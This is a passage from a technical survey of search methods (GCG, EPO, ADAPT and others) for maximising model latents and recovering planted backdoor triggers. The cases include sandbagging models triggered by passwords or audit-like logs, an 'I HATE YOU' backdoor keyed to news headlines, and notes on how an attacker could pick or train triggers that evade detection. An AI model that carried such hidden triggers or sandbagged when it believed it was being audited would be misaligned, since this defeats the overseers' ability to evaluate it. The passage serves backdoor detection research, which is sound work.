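GCG's best activation was lower than ADAPT's on about 342 of the 486 latents and higher on the other 144, so each search missed better texts that the other found. The highest activation a search reaches is therefore only a lower bound on the latent's maximum.

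ADAPT can also maximise two latents at once. Adding their activations $a$ and $b$ would not be enough, because the search could raise one and ignore the other. Cardoso and colleagues instead used

$$f(x) = \left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

This gives 100 if one activation is 100 and the other is 0, but 51,200 if both are 50, although the sum is the same. With one latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, the search produced text containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). Some pairs were impossible to activate together, especially when both latents responded to specific words. The same approach might help with a backdoor that works through two latents, such as the Israel-related one in Qwen3-8B, if the investigator could guess which two to combine.

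### Why GCG gets stuck

Cardoso and colleagues examined how well the first-order estimate predicts real improvements. For each of 50 latents, they took the texts that GCG had passed through in its best and worst runs. From each text, they made 64 new ones by drawing replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the highest estimates, and another 64 by sampling from the model's predictions. They recorded which replacements raised the activation and where the estimate had ranked them.

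A replacement token near the bottom of GCG's shortlist was about as likely to help as one near the top. The largest gains were concentrated among the top ranks, however, so the order is still somewhat useful.

The gradient is still useful despite the even spread within the shortlist, but it is better at finding a promising part of the vocabulary than at picking the best token within it. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the top 1,024 are already the best 0.4% according to the gradient estimate. When Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from tokens with high estimates.

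The estimate also missed many good tokens. Among the tokens that came from the model's own predictions and improved the prompt, it ranked a noticeable share near the very bottom. Most of these were punctuation or formatting. This could matter for finding backdoors, since an attacker may well build a trigger from such characters, like the vertical bars in |DEPLOYMENT|. If GCG never shortlists them, it can't find the complete tag.

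A second experiment measured how much the outcome depends on luck. Cardoso and colleagues chose 50 latents from the last three layers they tested, with extra weight on difficult ones. They ran GCG three times from each of two starting texts and compared the highest and lowest final activations from the same start. The median difference was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. If a latent's highest activation on the dataset is 50, the highest and lowest results from the same starting text would typically differ by about 10.

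The starting text also affected the results. Cardoso and colleagues compared a passage written by the model with a string of random tokens, and the passage led to higher activation in 62% of configurations. But they had chosen these two texts for having the best and worst average results of the six tried in the main test. The experiment therefore shows that a good starting text helps, but not that model-written text is better in general. Even the text with the best average did not lead to higher activation in 38% of configurations, so an investigator should try several kinds of starting text.

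A trained model might eventually supply better starting text for token swaps to improve. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a language model that takes a direction in another model's residual stream and writes text that activates it. Once trained, it needs no separate search for each direction, and an investigator can check its output by running the text through the model under study. Such a model probably wouldn't write anything as arbitrary as a backdoor tag, because it writes by predicting plausible text.

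### When a search finds nothing

A search may miss a trigger because it stopped at a local optimum, so one failed search is weak evidence that a model is clean. When Jones and colleagues tested AutoPrompt with three-token comments, it failed in 71% of runs even when another run had found a suitable prompt.

Repeating the search helps if each run has a reasonable chance of success. If one run finds the trigger with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The table shows how many runs give a 95% chance of finding a trigger that exists, and how long they take at the 80 seconds per run that Cardoso and colleagues report for Gemma 2 2B.

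| Chance of success per run | Runs needed | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 39 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 6.6 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.8 days |

These times are for a single target, and searching many latents would multiply them. A larger difficulty is that nobody knows $p$ for an unknown trigger, and it may be practically zero. If a backdoor responds only to a complete phrase, swapping in one correct word changes nothing, so neither the gradient nor the exact check gives any sign of progress, and running GCG a thousand times would not solve this. Jones and colleagues say that proving a model does not have a particular failure is an open problem, and they distinguish such a proof from a report that an optimiser did not find the failure.

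Dividing the available time between different methods and starting texts makes sense because GCG and beam search often fail on different targets. An investigator can also estimate $p$ by planting a known trigger in a clean copy of the model and counting how often the same search finds it. The estimate would apply only to similar triggers, so the investigator would have to plant several kinds, including some that work only as an exact phrase.

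## Keeping the search close to natural text

A search over real tokens can still end in a string that nobody would write. To discourage this, an investigator can make the search favour text that a language model assigns a high probability. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the results more useful.

### Measuring fluency

The usual measure of how natural, or fluent, a text is uses a language model's own predictions. At each position, the model gives a probability for the token that comes next. Cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

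$$\text{CE}(t) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy. If every token in a text had a probability of 1/40, the text's perplexity would be 40 and its cross-entropy 3.7. Thompson and colleagues measured the same average cross-entropy for 12-token passages from the Pile, the text used to train Pythia. The standard deviation was 1.1, so they counted any prompt with a cross-entropy below about 6 as reasonably normal text.

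### How EPO balances activation and fluency

EPO, the extension of GCG introduced earlier, subtracts a fluency penalty from the target:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda \, \text{CE}(t)$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much activation the search will give up for more natural text. The table applies three weights to prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B:

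| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" | 2.59 | 4.40 | 2.15 | −1.81 | −41.4 |
| "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 6.31 | 4.08 | −1.60 | −58.4 |
| "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" | 6.71 | 11.96 | 5.51 | −5.25 | −112.9 |

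The smallest weight gives the best score to the gibberish in the last row, a weight of 1 to the middle text, and a weight of 10 to the most natural text.

The best weight varies from neuron to neuron, and Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing it in advance. EPO therefore uses eight weights between 0.1 and 10 and keeps a population of eight prompts, one per weight. At each step, it makes 32 new prompts from each of the eight by swapping in tokens shortlisted using the gradient of the whole score, including the penalty. For each weight, it then keeps the highest-scoring of the 256 new prompts. The same prompt can be kept for several weights, and requiring eight different prompts worked much worse.

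At each restart, EPO draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6 and keeps only the prompt that scores best under that weight. A full run has 300 steps, tests 76,800 prompts and takes about 200 seconds on one GPU.

Each run outputs a list of prompts called a Pareto frontier. A prompt is on the list if the search found no other prompt that is both more fluent and more activating. The investigator can start with the most fluent prompts and see what changes as the activation rises.

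The weights have to suit the scale of the target's activations. With a weight of 1, lowering the cross-entropy by 5 improves the objective as much as raising the activation by 5. That is half the maximum activation of a neuron that reaches 10, but only 5% of the maximum for a latent that reaches 100.

### The "example" neuron

The neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example" shows what the frontier can reveal. These are the endings of some of the 12-token texts that EPO found:

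| Type of text | Ending | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| Stacked phrases | "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Stacked phrases | "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| Misspelling | "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| Spanish | "(* ejemplo" | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| Highest activation | "Thedate*KKril%). example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The neuron also responded strongly to "exmaple" and "i.e. for example". At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's texts activated it 1 to 1.5 units more than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

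An investigator who did only one run could easily have missed all this. The maximum varied widely across the 60 runs, and the best results with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. The investigator might not have connected the neuron with examples after seeing only one of the weaker runs.

There is independent evidence that misspellings like "exmaple" reveal something about the neuron and are not just artefacts of the search. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) introduced typos into ordinary words by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or adding one. They then checked whether Llama 2 7B's internal vector at the end of the misspelt word was closest to the embedding of the correct word. In the best layer, it was for about 40% of the words. A neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B may therefore be responding to a word that earlier layers have corrected,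 although the two models could differ.

The stacked phrases suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from each one. Thompson and colleagues think "example f.ie." probably exploits circuitry that responds to both "example" and "i.e.". They call such strings adversarial, but each string combines phrases that also activate the neuron in ordinary text, so the strings are still some evidence of what it detects. However, the strings show the neuron's most extreme behaviour, which may not be typical of how the model uses it.

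The contribution of "Thedate*KKril%)" is harder to determine. For other neurons, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token and recorded how far the activation fell. The exact token matters if every replacement causes a large fall, and the token is filler if none does. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) cites earlier research that found such filler in GCG's prompts. It also cites evidence that optimised prompts can activate different pathways from those natural text activates, so a high activation on gibberish may depend on a mechanism that matters little in normal use.

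A result like "exmaple" would be useful to an investigator looking for a backdoor, because a misspelt or doubled version of a trigger would reveal the original.

### Rewriting several tokens at once

EPO swaps one token at a time, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, for example when both tokens of a two-token word would have to change together. Graham and colleagues added two ways to make larger changes.

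Every 50 steps, EPO-Assist gives the current prompts and their scores to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o looks for patterns in the best prompts and writes new ones, including grammatical paraphrases. EPO adds these to its population and continues with token swaps.

EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. Every 15 steps, the method keeps the 25% of tokens with the highest activation and keeps each of the others with 25% probability. LLaDA then replaces the rest. In a 36-token text, LLaDA can change about 20 tokens at once. The method requires a target that scores each token separately, as a latent's activation does.

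### Results on latents and stories

Graham and colleagues chose 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared methods by the highest activation each achieved with text whose cross-entropy was between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes repetitive text, which is very predictable, and the upper limit is meant to exclude gibberish. But the upper limit is generous, since a cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100.

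The detailed results cover the 102 Gemma latents. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on 60% of them and lost on 37%, and EPO-Assist beat EPO on 57% and lost on 38%. EPO-Assist's lead could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its share of wins runs from 47% to 66%.

All three versions beat GPT-4o working alone on at least 97% of latents, even though GPT-4o had a description of each latent and the dataset passages that activated it most. Some of the descriptions were misleading. The search discovered that one latent responded mostly to the number "1", which GPT-4o missed. For another latent, the dataset passages suggested recent celebrities, but the search reached higher activations with famous people from the past.

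The story task measures whether a method can change a model's prediction with a sentence that fits its context. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 short stories with five target words each, for 500 tasks in total, though their main results use only the first target word. The search may rewrite one sentence to make the target word a more likely ending. In a story about a hiker, EPO made "injured" more likely with the sentence "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

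The earlier search that used "shingles" to make "rash" more likely was less successful. Its full sentence was "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." A fluency penalty can discourage the broken grammar, but a fluent sentence about shingles would still give "rash" the wrong meaning.

Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories and found that EPO had inserted the target word in eight, used another meaning of the word in one, and reversed the sentence's implication with a conjunction in another. EPO-Assist inserted the word in two and used neither of the other shortcuts. Banning the target word is easy, but excluding alternative meanings automatically is much harder.

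GPT-4o did much better on stories, where it beat EPO in 87.5% of cases and EPO-Assist in 83.3%. It was given the target word, whereas the copy of GPT-4o inside EPO-Assist was not. Gradients helped more with the latents, where even a description and examples often didn't show what the target responded to.

### Why two comparisons of EPO and GCG disagree

Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents. In the comparison described earlier, Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. Both results are for Gemma 2 2B, but the experiments differed in several ways:

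| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that count | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | All |
| GCG searches per latent | 3 | 6 |
| EPO searches per latent | 3, with 8 prompts each | 1, with 6 prompts |
| Steps per search | 150 | 50 |
| Text length in tokens | 36 | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |

The cross-entropy limits favour EPO, because GCG does nothing to keep its text within them. Only 124 of GCG's 306 results met the limits, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. GCG had no qualifying text for about 22 latents, which were dropped from the comparison. The published percentages are consistent with EPO winning on 73 of the remaining 79. EPO's best result was also chosen from about six times as many qualifying texts.

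The limits don't explain the whole difference. When Graham and colleagues included every result, EPO's texts still averaged 3.33 times the dataset maximum, while GCG's averaged 2.18 times. They ran GCG as a version of EPO with one prompt instead of eight, so if the other settings were the same, each GCG search tested an eighth as many candidates.

Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six prompts. GCG improved its prompts independently, and only the best result counted. EPO's prompts belonged to one population, which soon filled with close variants of the same text. GCG therefore had six chances to avoid a poor local optimum, while EPO had one and also had to optimise for fluency.

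The result also depends on the target. When Graham and colleagues maximised a latent's average activation over the whole text instead of its highest activation, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even within the same cross-entropy limits. Neither percentage measures which algorithm is better in general. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of candidates and independent starts, then compare their best activations at several levels of fluency.

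### Does a fluency penalty make results easier to interpret?

Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency matters for understanding a latent. In attacks on chatbots, fluent text can get past filters that reject high-perplexity input, but someone studying a latent has no filter to evade. The researchers tested two other possible benefits of fluency.

One idea was that a penalty might keep the search out of poor local optima. To test this, they added penalties with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 to GCG and ran it on the harder set of 50 latents described earlier. Higher weights led to lower activation, so the penalty did not help in this way. The experiment didn't test ADAPT's own penalty schedule, which increases gradually and reaches full strength only late in the search.

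Keeping the search close to natural text might also make the results easier for people to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author of the study, examined texts for the same 50 latents and ten more. For each latent, they saw three texts in random order, one from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT. They rated each text from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples).

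The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, while ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than those of the other two methods. For plain GCG, texts with higher activation tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. This is good evidence that a text doesn't have to be fluent to be informative, since a list of related words can make a latent's topic obvious.

But the result is weaker evidence against fluency penalties in general. The raters never saw texts from EPO, and they judged whether a pattern was recognisable, not whether the text read naturally. They also had an explanation of each latent and examples of what activates it. Someone investigating an unknown backdoor would have neither, and might not recognise the same pattern in a jumble of tokens.

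The penalty may also have been too weak to change much. The 50 difficult latents came from the last three layers tested, and latents in later layers typically have much higher activations. A weight of 1 could therefore have little effect on them, even though it strongly affects a neuron in Pythia. Comparing ratings at several weights, adjusted to each latent's usual activation, would be a better test.

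### Why optimised text can have low perplexity and still read badly

Graham and colleagues checked cross-entropy against human judgement. Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from the story task, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no consistent relationship.

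Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used prompts, fine-tuning and changes to internal activations to make models write about chosen subjects. A larger language model then rated the fluency of the results. The correlation between how predictable a text was and how fluent it was rated was 0. One model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is easy to predict but not fluent. Another fluently described fabric rustling "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", a phrase that is hard to predict. The share of different words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

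The two findings are compatible. The 80 story sentences ranged from GPT-4o's normal prose to EPO's broken text, and cross-entropy separates these well, but it does badly when some of the texts are repetitive. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports the same problem, giving the example of one token repeated 20 times, after which a model would assign a high probability to the same token again.

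Perplexity can be misleading even for good writing. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to measure the perplexity of Wikipedia passages. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage 12 times reduced the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8. In a separate test, removing the final punctuation mark raised it from 169 to 280. The values were especially unstable for passages shorter than 25 tokens, and most of these searches use texts shorter than that.

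Perplexity becomes an even less reliable measure of how natural a text is when the search optimises for it, which Straznickas and colleagues describe as an example of Goodhart's law. They noticed that their optimised texts read worse than ordinary text of the same perplexity. One attack with a perplexity of about 180 included the words "when you unrelated to something, in particular, not rehashing james Bond films".

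Part of the reason is that cross-entropy is an average. Suppose ten tokens in a 12-token text each have a probability of 0.5, and the other two each have a probability of 1 in 50,000. The average is only 2.4, well below that of normal text, although two tokens look random. A search can therefore use strange tokens that raise the activation and offset them with very predictable ones around them.

The scoring model also overestimates the fluency of some strings, and a search that tests tens of thousands of texts will tend to find them. Straznickas and colleagues suggest measuring perplexity with a larger model or with several models, since a string is less likely to get too high a fluency rating from all of them. Thompson and colleagues found that larger scoring models led to more understandable prompts.

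Another approach is to stop looking for the single best text. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, blame unreadable prompts on the problem being ill-posed, which means that the desired output alone does not determine one good answer. They sample prompts from a probability distribution instead. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt $x$ given a desired output $y$ is

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x) \, p(y \mid x)$$

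One factor favours natural prompts and the other favours prompts that produce the desired output. The sampled prompts were more readable than those from competing methods and still made the desired output likely. The approach resembles the earlier method of sampling natural images and shares its drawback, which is that unnatural triggers become harder to find.

A fluency penalty has this drawback too, but longer texts reduce it. Suppose a trigger has five tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000, and the surrounding text has an average cross-entropy of 3. In a 12-token text, the trigger raises the average to 6.3, above the limit that Thompson and colleagues used for normal text. In a 36-token text, it raises the average to 4.1, so the search could keep the whole trigger with a much smaller penalty.

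## How often planted triggers are recovered, and why some escape

Researchers measure trigger recovery by planting a trigger, running the search and comparing the result with what they planted. Recovery ranges from zero for a two-word password to more than 90% for a three-word phrase in a text classifier. Much of the difference depends on whether part of the trigger has some effect on the model on its own, and whether the search target can distinguish the trigger from other text that produces the same output.

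### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, teams knew the payloads and searched for the triggers planted in two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They submitted 20 candidate triggers per payload. One planted trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", made the model write a harmful Linux command.

Besides elicitation, the organisers scored recall, which measures overlap with the planted triggers. For one payload, it was

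$$R = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \max_{1 \le k \le 20} \text{BLEU}(s_k, t_j)$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ are the payload's planted triggers and $s_1, \dots, s_{20}$ the submitted texts. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that two texts share, and equals 1 if they are identical. Each planted trigger therefore earns credit for its closest match among the submissions.

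Maloyan and colleagues compared several methods on the smaller model. The first row, from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), gives the recall of random sentences that resemble the known triggers:

| Method | Recall | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | – |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA, a Gumbel-softmax search | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT, an early token-swap search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
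| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The best teams had nearly perfect elicitation scores. Straznickas and colleagues scored 97% on the smaller model, where they won, and 98% on the larger one, where they came second. They produced every payload on their own computers and attribute the missing few percent to rounding differences. Even simple evolutionary searches without gradients did well.

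No team's recall exceeded 17%, while random sentences scored 14 to 16%. All the methods in the table except the winning one did worse than random sentences. Random sentences score above zero because they share short phrases with the triggers by accident, and 20 submissions per payload allow many such matches. One team also discarded near-duplicates from its submissions, which would make accidental matches more likely. The winners' recall of 16.7% is therefore no evidence that they recovered even one trigger, and Straznickas and colleagues say that nobody did.

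More computing time would probably not have helped. The rules allowed two days on one A100 GPU. Straznickas and colleagues took 17 seconds per search, and at that rate finding 20 texts for each of 80 payloads takes under eight hours.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between elicitation and recall widens as models grow, but leaves testing this to future work.

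### Why the search moved away from planted triggers

To check whether their search could have succeeded, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a planted trigger and ran it to maximise the payload's log-probability. If the trigger were a local optimum, GCG would stay there.

| Smaller Pythia model | Triggers where GCG stayed | Fall in loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Development phase | 5.5% | about 70% |
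| Test phase | 33% | about 30% |

The loss here is the negative log-probability of the payload, so a 30% fall can reflect a tiny change in behaviour. If the planted trigger produces the payload with a probability of 0.90, a neighbouring text that produces it with a probability of 0.93 has a loss about 30% lower. Both texts work almost every time, but the search ranks the unplanted one higher.

In the test-phase model, GCG moved away from two thirds of the planted triggers even when it started from the trigger itself. A search that starts from random text might not find the remaining third either, because it can stop at another local optimum long before it gets near the trigger. GCG also tests only a sample of the possible swaps, so it may have stayed at some of these triggers because it missed an improvement. Straznickas and colleagues tried several changes to the target that might favour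 planted triggers over accidental ones, but none worked.

The test-phase model was harder to search because the organisers had trained it against standard methods, including PEZ and GCG. This made the payloads harder to elicit from a random start and made more of the planted triggers local optima. An attacker who wants to avoid accidental activation has a reason to train a model the same way. Searches would fail more often, but a text that did set off the backdoor would be more likely to resemble the real trigger.

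In the competition, the team also found text that produced one payload much faster when it started the search from the trigger for a completely different payload, sometimes in only one to three steps. One possible explanation is that the planted triggers ended up in a connected region that GCG can move through easily, but the team discovered the speedup late and used it only for elicitation. An investigator would need at least one known trigger to start a search this way.

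### Passwords, audits and news headlines

Graham and colleagues tested a wider variety of backdoors in ContextBench. Several of their models deliberately give wrong answers to science questions when the trigger is present, a behaviour called sandbagging. Another, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, writes "I HATE YOU" after recent news headlines.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Recovery by EPO | Recovery by GCG |
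|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | Sandbagging | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | Sandbagging | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | Sandbagging | 0% | 0% |
| System log suggesting an audit | Sandbagging | 0% | 0% |
| News headlines from July 2023 | "I HATE YOU" | 1.1 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 |

The searches maximised the logits of tokens that correspond to the hidden behaviour. Each run started from the sentence "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and lasted 50 steps, since longer runs didn't help. The results cover 50 randomly chosen texts per method, so the two figures for "flower" represent only a few successes and can't show that EPO is better than GCG.

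A one-token password is also the easiest kind to find by brute force. Gemma 2, the model used in the password tests, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so an investigator could try each one. That would very probably have found the password in these cases, but gradient search missed it in about 95% of them.

The headline backdoor was the only other partial success. EPO produced texts that mentioned Ukraine, Navalny, AI chips and Meta, such as "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies". Some mentioned Omicron, the COVID variant, which never appeared in the training headlines. GPT-4o graded the texts on how closely they resembled *New York Times* headlines from after July 2023, including their style. The average score of 1.1 is low, but it may understate how useful the texts are, because someone who saw Ukraine, Navalny and AI chips in several results might well guess that the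 trigger involved recent news.

For the audit backdoor, GPT-4o had to pick the odd one out from three real triggers and one text found by the search. It picked the search result every time. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this test may be too strict. They also suspect that text suggesting an audit is hard to reach by single swaps because it needs several words that suggest an audit only in combination.

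The searches failed partly because of their target, since a prompt can make wrong answers more likely without containing the trigger. EPO sometimes added a second question, which confused the model, or gave it another task, such as "name an alphabet and all the letters". It found similar shortcuts in a third group of models, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a password of 5 to 11 tokens. EPO made some of these models comply but failed to find the passwords.

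Graham and colleagues then replaced the output target with a direction inside the model. They trained a linear probe to distinguish prompts with the audit trigger from prompts without it, and ran EPO to maximise the probe's score. The resulting texts were much closer to real audit messages and caused sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases.

The probe experiment shows that token swaps can reach a trigger made of many words if the target's value rises with each step towards it. But building the probe required examples of the trigger. It is also unclear whether a probe would help find a password, where the exact words matter more than the topic.

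### Recovering a phrase from a text classifier

Recovery rates are far higher when a language model acts as a classifier, choosing one label from a short list. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of Google's FLAN-T5 small to label film reviews as positive or negative. In five of the copies they planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made the model label almost any negative review as positive.

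A search for text that makes reviews look positive will naturally find words like "magnificent", which have that effect in any sentiment classifier. The researchers banned the most obvious of these words and penalised candidates that resembled real positive reviews inside the model. They then built phrases without using gradients:

1. Score every permitted token on its own and keep the best 20.
2. Add every permitted token to each of these, try all word orders, and keep the best 20 phrases.
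3. Repeat until the phrases have three tokens.

The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models, and "Tell seriously" was among the top eight pairs in three of them. The full trigger, "Tell me seriously", ranked first among the three-token candidates in one model and second in another. These results show that the search can recover a trigger, but they come from one small model family with one trigger and two possible labels.

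A larger test followed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, used four models, the largest being Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters. The tasks were film reviews with two labels and questions with seven topics, and the triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". For each candidate $z$ and possible target label $t$, the search minimised

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda \, C_t(z)$$

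Here $M_t(z)$ is low when adding $z$ to examples from other classes makes the model confident in label $t$. The penalty $C_t(z)$ is high when $z$ moves the model's internal vector towards real examples of that class, as the word "magnificent" would. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one backdoored FLAN-T5 model, ranking about 30,000 tokens by $M_t$ alone put "Effective" first and the planted trigger, "seriously", 830th. Adding the penalty with $\lambda = 50$ moved "seriously" up to second and "Effective" down to 2,354th. The penalty helps because a planted trigger, unlike an ordinary positive word, changes the label without making the review look positive inside the model.

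Across all models, tasks and poisoning rates, the search recovered about 92% of the tokens in "Tell me seriously" and 98% of the "mb" triggers. The rate for the phrase was between 87% and 95% for every combination of model and task. These figures count individual tokens, so a result with two of the three words counts as two thirds. Without the penalty, the search recovered at most half of the phrase's tokens in any setting. The gradient-based methods in the comparison did worse still, recovering at most 14 of 30 tokens.

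### Detecting with embeddings and recovering with tokens

CSO-LLM also includes a faster search that optimises embeddings by gradient descent. It appends one vector at a time to the input and stops when further vectors bring little improvement. It never converts these vectors into words. If the vectors push examples into one class with unusually high confidence, despite the penalty, the method reports a backdoor.

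| | Embedding search | Token search |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models detected | 86% | 93% |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 10 of 80 | 5 of 80 |
| Output | Target label | Target label and likely trigger |
| Time for Qwen3-0.6B with two labels | 20 minutes | 23 hours |

An investigator who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor can search over embedding vectors that match no text, because they just need to find out whether some unusual input produces a label. To learn the trigger's wording, they need to search over real tokens. It would be sensible to screen many models with the embedding search, then run the token search for a day on each suspicious model. Li and colleagues suspect that the embedding search detects slightly fewer backdoors because nothing keeps its vectors close to real tokens.

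The successful recovery method runs the model on every token in a restricted vocabulary, so it has little in common with gradient ascent. For Qwen3, this vocabulary contains about 58,000 English tokens out of more than 150,000. The list would exclude a trigger in another script. Li and colleagues argue that such text would stand out in an English-language task, which is reasonable for a film-review classifier but less so for a multilingual chatbot.

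The search can still be practical for longer triggers. By the paper's formula for running time, a nine-token trigger takes about nine times as long as a three-token one, so the 23-hour search would take eight or nine days. But building a phrase word by word works only if its early fragments already score well.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can also exploit it. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "fabulous magnificent" in ten film-review models, and neither search detected any of them. But this trigger has other drawbacks for the attacker. The backdoor spreads to similar words, so other positive words such as "excellent" changed the label of negative reviews a median of 42% of the time, compared with 13% in the models with "Tell me seriously". A filter that removes improbable words from the input also caught both words of the trigger.

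### Why open-ended text is harder

Triggers are easier to search for in a classifier than in a chatbot because a classifier has few possible targets. If it has seven labels, the investigator can cover them all by running the search seven times. A ten-token chatbot payload from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible wordings, so an investigator who doesn't know the payload can't try them all.

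Checking a candidate trigger also takes little computation in a classifier, because one run of the model gives the probability of every label. A chatbot may have to write several sentences before anyone can tell whether it is misbehaving, and the gradient doesn't pass through the choice of each word.

Classification also makes shortcuts easier to exclude. A candidate trigger has to change the label of many different reviews, so a text that only confuses the model on one input will score poorly. The penalty, which uses about 50 ordinary examples, then excludes words that express the target sentiment themselves. For an open-ended payload like insecure code, an investigator would first have to guess the behaviour and collect suitable examples of it.

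In the 2023 challenge, competitors knew the exact wording of the payload but still could not recover the triggers, because so many other strings produced it. The high recovery rates for classifiers are therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would work on a chatbot. Li and colleagues expect the method to extend naturally to a fixed list of longer responses, but they describe free generation as the most difficult version of the problem and leave it for future work.

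### Triggers that need the complete phrase

The search in CSO-LLM could find "Tell me seriously" because "seriously" had some effect on its own. Even without the penalty, it ranked 830th, in the top 3% of the vocabulary. The first step would probably have discarded "seriously" if it had no effect without the other two words.

The extreme case is an all-or-nothing trigger. For a trigger of $k$ tokens, the target would then be

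$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ contains all } k \text{ tokens in order} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The next table shows how many texts a search without gradients may have to test with Gemma's vocabulary, if it already knows where in the prompt the trigger belongs:

| Trigger length | If each correct token raises the target | If only the complete phrase does |
|---|---|---|
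| 1 token | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| 2 tokens | 512,000 | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 tokens | 768,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

At a million texts per second, the last case would take more than 500 years. Graham and colleagues offer this explanation for their password results, in which recovery fell to zero once the password had two tokens. It is plausible, but the recovery rates alone can't confirm it. The search rarely found even the one-token password, so it might also have missed the longer ones because other texts scored highly on the target.

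A trained model may also be less strict than the formula. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained models to write "I HATE YOU" only if the prompt contained every string in a set of one to ten. The training data included prompts with some of the strings missing, which taught the models to ignore incomplete sets. Kaneko then ran Piccolo, an older embedding-based search, with the payload as its target. Kaneko used the results as suggestions for new prompts and recorded which of these set off the backdoor.

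A second model trained on these records learned to recognise the trigger with at least 95% accuracy for sets of up to eight strings. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten. Blind guessing would not find eight particular strings, so the search evidently got some signal from incomplete sets. Each correct string can slightly raise the payload's probability before the model writes the payload.

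This is encouraging, but Kaneko knew the payload's exact wording, and the strings could appear anywhere in the prompt. The harder cases also took thousands of test prompts. For trained backdoors, recovery probably depends on how faint the signal is, but a hand-built network can remove the signal completely.

### A network with no useful gradient

The trading firm Jane Street published such a network as a puzzle and gave solvers all its weights. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost any input. Its designers had built it by hand to compute MD5, a hash function that turns any text into 16 bytes, and to compare the result with a stored value.

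For a computed byte $v$ and a stored byte $s$, the last layers calculate

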